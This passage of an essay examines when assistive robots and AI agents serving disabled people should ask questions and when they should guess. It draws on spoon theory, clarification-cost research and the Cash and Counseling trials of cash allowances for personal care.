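They should therefore help to define it. Sturgeon and colleagues list six theories behind their benchmark, from fields such as philosophy and interface design, but none from the disability movement. Disabled people might have suggested different tests. The benchmark's unusual preferences, such as the fondness for palindromes, are deliberately arbitrary, but a disabled person's often have a practical reason that the assistant doesn't know. For example, a man might turn down a cheaper flat because his wheelchair won't fit through the bathroom door. A useful test would check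 whether the assistant helps him rent the flat he asked for without making him explain why.

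## When should speed and ease come before control?

People who want to direct their own lives don't want to make every decision, because each one takes attention. For someone who is in pain, exhausted or typing with their eyes, a question from a machine can be more of a burden than a wrong guess. This is the best argument for assistance that maximizes efficiency, and disabled people have made it themselves.

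### What decisions cost

In 2003 Christine Miserandino, an American writer with lupus, explained her illness to a friend by handing over spoons from nearby tables. Each spoon stood for a little of the day's energy, and every task used some of that energy. In her account, quoted in Stimpunks' *Spoon Theory*, being ill means having to make choices that other people never think about. "The healthy have the luxury of a life without choices", she wrote. The independent living movement fought for more choices, but Miserandino was worn out by the many she already had.

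Some disabled people now use AI to save this energy. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group*, Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues (2026) interviewed each other about AI and published the answers under composite names. "Jay", a blind professor, feels bad about using a bot to write to a human. But Jay loses working time to barriers that shouldn't exist, and says part of the motivation "comes from anger, quite frankly". "Taylor", a neurodivergent student, lets software reschedule events and finish emails during episodes of chronic pain. The group calls the time disabled people lose in this way a "disability tax".

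Others use AI to get their thoughts in order. In *The Labor of Storytelling* (2026), a person with a chronic illness says they "blurt out everything" to an AI, which then picks out what matters for a particular conversation. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) cites research in which neurodivergent people used AI to cope with fatigue and brain fog.

Carers are also scarce. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a million Americans can't eat without help. If a care worker has four people to feed, letting the first person make every choice may take so long that the fourth person's lunch goes cold.

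Speed therefore matters partly because it supports self-direction. The woman who lets her assistant dress her gains time for whatever she likes. But people who want speed in one task may refuse it in another. Everyone in Madan's group declined to use AI for research or creative work, where it might flatten their style or spoil their enjoyment. Taylor had spent "a very long time learning how to think" and didn't want to lose the skill.

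### When a system should ask

A system that helps someone has to decide, over and over, whether to ask or to guess. A simple rule covers most cases:

ask if (chance of a wrong guess × loss if wrong) + value of deciding for oneself > cost of asking

The value of deciding is what the choice is worth to the person apart from any better result. The cost of asking includes time, effort, pain and delay. All the terms need the same unit, such as the minutes a person would give up to avoid the loss or to have the choice. The numbers in these three illustrations are invented:

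- **The next bite.** A feeding robot guesses which food a woman wants next and is wrong 30% of the time. A wrong bite bothers her as much as losing 10 seconds, so the expected loss is 3 seconds. Answering a question costs her 8 seconds. When she is talking to a friend, choosing is worth only 1 second to her. When she is alone with a favourite meal, it is worth 10.
- **A medicine dose.** A man's pill box says one tablet and an older list says two. The system is 98% sure that one is right. A mistake could cost him a day in bed, which he counts as 600 minutes, so the expected loss is 12 minutes. Deciding is worth 5 minutes to him, and a question costs 2.
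- **A routine form.** A woman is renewing a parking permit, and nothing has changed since last year. There is a 1% chance of an error that would take an hour to fix, an expected loss of 0.6 minutes. She types with her eyes, so confirming the details would take 3 minutes. She doesn't care about deciding any of it.

| | Expected loss | Value of deciding | Cost of asking | Full rule | Rule without the value of deciding |
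|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bite, with a friend | 3 seconds | 1 second | 8 seconds | Guess | Guess |
| Bite, alone | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | Ask | Guess |
| Medicine | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask | Ask |
| Form | 0.6 minutes | 0 | 3 minutes | Guess | Guess |

Without the middle term, this rule considers only efficiency. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for AI agents, in which the agent estimates how much an answer would improve the result and asks only if that outweighs the burden of the question. The two rules lead to the same decisions about the medicine and the form, but to different ones about the woman's dinner alone, where little is at stake except her wish to choose.

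They will differ more often as AI improves, because the first term shrinks as a system guesses better. An efficient system that always guessed correctly would never ask anything, so the woman would get the bite she wanted every time without choosing one. The independent living movement would object to this, though people who care only about results would see nothing wrong with it.

Some researchers use scores that penalize robots for every question they ask. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus its average number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, while one that asks one question at every step and is always right scores 0.5.

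A robot that treats its questions only as a burden can give less help to the people who find them hardest to answer. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much work it was to answer a feeding robot's questions. Fourteen people with mobility impairments and three therapists imitating impairments reported a slightly higher workload than 89 non-disabled people (0.40 compared with 0.36). They then simulated a robot that asks only when it is unsure enough to justify the predicted workload. With the non-disabled group's figures, the robot scored 0.67 for picking up food. With the other group's figures, it asked less and scored 0.34, while a robot that always asked scored 0.73.

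For this group, the selective robot and the one that always asked scored almost the same on a measure combining success and workload, with 0.34 for the selective robot and 0.36 for the other. Giving even a little weight to users having a say would favour the robot that always asked. The selective robot did better in a trial with 19 people, one of whom had a severe mobility impairment. It succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and added less workload than one that always asked.

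The simple rule also assumes that people give correct answers. Pathak and Krishna (2026) drop this assumption in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* In their example, a robot has failed at a task and can either try a repair or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1 unit, the wrong one costs 11, and asking costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time.

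If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 units for guessing and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the penalty is 3.0 for guessing and 4.8 for asking, so it should ask only if the person values being consulted at more than 1.8 units. Few people care about diagnosing a slippery gripper themselves, so here the robot should probably choose whichever option has the lower penalty.

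The AI models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't change how often they asked questions when the penalty for each question quadrupled. That is a serious fault in a product for disabled people, because answering takes far longer by eye-typing than by speech, and a sensible number of questions for one user may be far too many for another.

### How much is deciding worth?

There is good evidence that people value control in general. Netten, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Outcomes of social care for adults*, developed ASCOT, a British measure of quality of life that covers eight areas, including food, safety, dignity and control over daily life. They surveyed 500 members of the public and 458 people who used equipment services, and found no substantial difference between the two groups' preferences. Both groups valued the best level of control more than the best level of any other area, and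 considered its worst level worse than that of any other area.

*Dutch translation and cross-cultural validation of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* quotes ASCOT's definition of control, which includes being able to "have things done for you as you like and when you want". The woman whose assistant dresses her as she instructs could therefore get the top score for control.

Economists have also tried to separate the value of control from the value of its results. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), people in France and Japan placed a significant value on keeping control for its own sake. The only significant motive was a desire for self-reliance, not for power or for independence from others. This conflicts slightly with the view of the disability movement, which doesn't regard self-reliance as the goal. But these were economic experiments, and people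 may feel differently about help with washing.

None of this shows how much time a person would give up to be asked a single question. Suppose a woman would give up an hour a day to keep control of her meals, and she eats 60 bites a day. That averages a minute per bite, but she may not want to choose every bite. Choosing the dishes and the pace might give her nearly all the control she values.

The system therefore can't calculate the middle term from population averages. Its maker may also prefer to set the term to zero, because questions make a product look slow. It would be better for the system to let users set the term, starting with a broad question such as whether they want to choose each bite tonight.

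### Cash in place of agency care

The Cash and Counseling trials tested what happens when disabled people get more control over their care as a whole. Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida ran the trials for people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Between 1998 and 2002, 5,581 adults and 1,002 children enrolled (Brown, Carlson and colleagues, 2007, *Cash & Counseling*). Researchers offered a randomly chosen half of them a monthly allowance instead of agency care. The typical allowance was $313 in Arkansas, about $830 in Florida and $1,097 in New Jersey.

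Participants could hire anyone they liked, including relatives (though not spouses in Arkansas), or buy equipment and other help. Each wrote a spending plan. Counsellors gave advice, and a bookkeeping service handled wages and taxes. Participants who couldn't or didn't want to manage the money could name a relative or friend as their representative.

Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being*, compared the groups after nine months. Contractures, in which joints stiffen and lose movement, are one possible sign of poor care:

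| | Very satisfied with life: allowance group | Very satisfied with life: agency group | New or worse contractures: allowance group | New or worse contractures: agency group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, younger adults | 43.4% | 22.9% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Arkansas, older adults | 55.5% | 37.0% | 15.9% | 19.7% |
| New Jersey, younger adults | 37.5% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| New Jersey, older adults | 47.1% | 25.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
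| Florida, younger adults | 63.5% | 50.2% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Florida, older adults | 35.9% | 27.9% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The allowance group was more satisfied with life in all six comparisons, and its members were much more likely to have their needs met. The group did not do worse on any of 11 measures of health problems in any state or age group, and it did significantly better in about a third of these comparisons. Critics had feared that workers without agency training would harm people.

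The allowance changed people's access to paid care as well as their control over it. Agencies in Arkansas were so short of workers that only 68% of the younger adults in the agency group were getting any paid care, compared with 95% of those offered the allowance. Some of the improvement there must come from having help at all. But Brown and colleagues found that the allowance group generally received slightly fewer hours of care in total, because relatives did less unpaid work, and that its advantage remained after they accounted for the amount of benefit.

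Disappointment could also have widened the gap. Everyone who enrolled had wanted the allowance, and Brown and colleagues thank the agency group for completing interviews although its members were "often terribly disappointed". People who have just missed out on something may rate their lives a little lower. This might explain part of the difference in satisfaction, though it could hardly explain differences in contractures. Only 6% to 10% of eligible adults enrolled, so the trials also can't show how the rest would have managed.

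The allowance didn't save money. In the first year, Medicaid spent about twice as much on personal care for the allowance group in Arkansas as for the agency group, mainly because the agencies hadn't delivered the care the state had approved. Judging the programme only by cost per person would count that undelivered care as a saving. Lower spending on other services, such as nursing homes, made up for part of the extra spending. In the second year, total costs for adults were about 12% higher in Florida and New Jersey, and 5% higher in Arkansas, where the difference could have been due to chance.

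### The burden of being an employer

More than 30% of adults left the programme within a year. Those who chose to leave usually did so because they couldn't find or replace a worker, not because they disliked the programme. Having control meant they had to find workers themselves, which they couldn't do or didn't want to do.

Only 42% of older people in Florida's allowance group received any allowance in the first year, compared with 89% of younger adults in Arkansas. Florida's programme emphasised participants' control, so its counsellors weren't sure how much to help with the spending plan. They held back because they thought anyone who needed a lot of help with it probably couldn't manage their own care. Arkansas required its counsellors to get each plan finished within 45 days. More people took charge of their care where counsellors did more of the paperwork. An AI assistant that drafted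 the plan, the job advert and the rota might have the same effect.

More than two-thirds of the workers whom participants hired had already been caring for them without pay, and most were relatives. Family carers in the allowance group generally reported less strain than those in the agency group. But relatives who became paid workers had more emotional strain than agency workers and felt constantly on call. *Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs* (Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) drew on 76 case studies of participants and found that significant needs remained, including carers' need for a break.

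Later research is more mixed. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities* describes an English study in which people with learning disabilities who had personal budgets rated their health slightly worse than others did, while people with mental health problems rated it slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant. *Benefits and challenges of a personal budget* summarises an American study in which all the participants were satisfied, but five representatives found the rules confusing and worried about how little money remained after they had paid the workers.

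The approach has still spread. *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* (Mahoney and Putnam, 2019) reports that over 1.1 million people in the United States manage their own services. The evidence supports offering people this control, with plenty of help to use it, but not making everyone an employer.

### Emergencies, bad days and dementia

In an emergency, asking first causes a dangerous delay. If a man is choking, a helper should act and explain afterwards. But people can often decide in advance what counts as an emergency. A woman who has short epileptic seizures may not want an ambulance every time, so she could tell her assistant to call one only if a seizure lasts longer than five minutes or she has hit her head. Without such an instruction, a cautious company would probably program the assistant to call every time, and she would make many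 unnecessary trips to hospital.

Changes in a person's judgement are harder to plan for. A man with bipolar disorder might, while well, ask his assistant to hold any purchase over $500 for two days if he becomes manic. But someone or something has to decide whether he is manic, and if the software does, he may one day have to prove that he is well before he can buy a piano. He could limit this risk by allowing the software only to delay purchases, not refuse them, and by naming a friend who has to confirm that something is wrong. He should also be able to cancel the arrangement, but the cancellation would need to take two days as well, because otherwise he could cancel it while manic and make the purchase immediately.

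The whole rule still applies to people with dementia or intellectual disability, but the balance changes. Questions may confuse or upset someone with dementia, which adds a reason not to ask. A daughter who has known her father's tastes for fifty years may guess well, so she risks less by deciding for him. But he may still enjoy choosing. A man who can't compare care agencies can often choose between two shirts if someone holds them up.

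Other people's fears also affect how much these users are allowed to decide. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of generative AI for people with cognitive impairment, included seven doctors and seven family members as well as patients. The patients' AI tools ranged from medical question-answering to emotional companionship. Strict limits make sense for medical questions because a wrong answer can do serious harm. A worried relative may want the same limits on a chat about football, even though they wouldn't protect anyone in that case.

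Most of the younger adults in Florida's Cash and Counseling program had developmental disabilities, and this group did better with the allowance. But representatives often helped to manage it, so the results don't show how much the participants themselves decided. A mother may be delighted with the worker she has hired for her son, even though he might have chosen someone else. Supported decision-making would require her to find out whom he would prefer.

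### Who gets the time that a machine saves

The case for efficiency depends on the disabled person getting the benefit. Suppose a robot can dress the woman in fifteen minutes, the same time her personal assistant takes. The robot saves her no time, but it saves whoever pays the assistant about 91 hours of wages a year, and she loses someone who might also have made the coffee and noticed that she looked ill. The decision is hers, and she may still prefer the robot for privacy or because an assistant is sometimes off sick.

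Funders look for such savings. When calculating allowances, Arkansas and Florida discounted the value of people's care plans by roughly 10% to 20% because agencies had historically delivered less care than the plans promised. Brown and colleagues found that neither state ended up paying less than the expected cost of the approved care. But they warn that such discounts could leave some people with too little money, and say that a shortage of agency workers shouldn't be a reason for states to cut allowances.

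AI could lead to the same kind of cut. If an agent takes over a disabled man's forms, his funder may remove the three hours a week that his assistant spent on them. He would then have no one to check the agent's work, and he couldn't use the freed hours for things he cares about, such as a trip to the swimming pool. A funder who wants him to benefit from the time saved should let him keep the hours for at least a trial period and decide how to use them.

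### Handing over a task and taking it back

A person can decide once and let the helper apply the decision many times. In Cash and Counseling, the bookkeeper paid for anything covered by the participant's spending plan without asking again, and a counsellor had to authorise anything else. This kept misuse of the money rare, but it gave the programme the final say on exceptions. An AI agent could send the exceptions to the user instead. For example, a man might tell it to reorder his catheters when ten are left, and to ask him if the brand changes or the price rises by more than 10%. If giving the instruction takes him five minutes and answering a question about each order would have taken thirty seconds, he saves time from the eleventh order onwards.

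Standing instructions only work if the user can limit what the agent can access. Jay would like an AI to search through a mass of work email, but Google's controls are "all or nothing", and the account also contains students' data, so Jay goes without valuable help. Finer permissions would give Jay more control and more speed.

An assistant also needs to ask fewer questions when its actions are easy to reverse. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and letting the user correct it. When corrections were easy, it often calculated that a question would add nothing. In household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a system specially trained to ask, and needed about a fifth as many questions.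 Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they reasoned more, so a higher reasoning setting won't necessarily make an agent consult its user more.

The users in these experiments were AI simulations that knew exactly what they wanted. Real people can correct only the mistakes they notice. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong delivery date, and asking the user takes half a minute. If the user always notices a wrong date and can fix it in one minute, the expected loss from not asking is 0.2 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. If the user misses half the errors, and each missed error wastes 30 minutes, the expected loss is 3.1 minutes, so the agent should ask. A blind person whose shopping site doesn't work with a screen reader may miss errors that a sighted neighbour would notice, so the agent may need to ask the blind person even when it could go ahead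 for the neighbour.

Reviewing the agent's work afterwards can catch some of what people miss, if the record is short enough to read. A weekly list of everything an agent did may take longer to check than the tasks would have taken. A more useful record would list what was new, expensive or hard to undo, and keep the rest available for anyone who wants to look.

Finally, people need to be able to take a task back. Cash and Counseling participants dismissed relatives and friends when they had to, and almost all those who weren't receiving the allowance after nine months were getting agency care instead, so trying to manage their own care hadn't left them without help. With AI, taking a task back may also depend on remembering how to do it. Madan and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which skills to protect. For example, a researcher might let AI update the lab's website but learn to write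 data analysis code without it. The woman with the parking permit has no skill like this to protect, but to take the task back she needs the login, last year's form and a council that still accepts applications from people.
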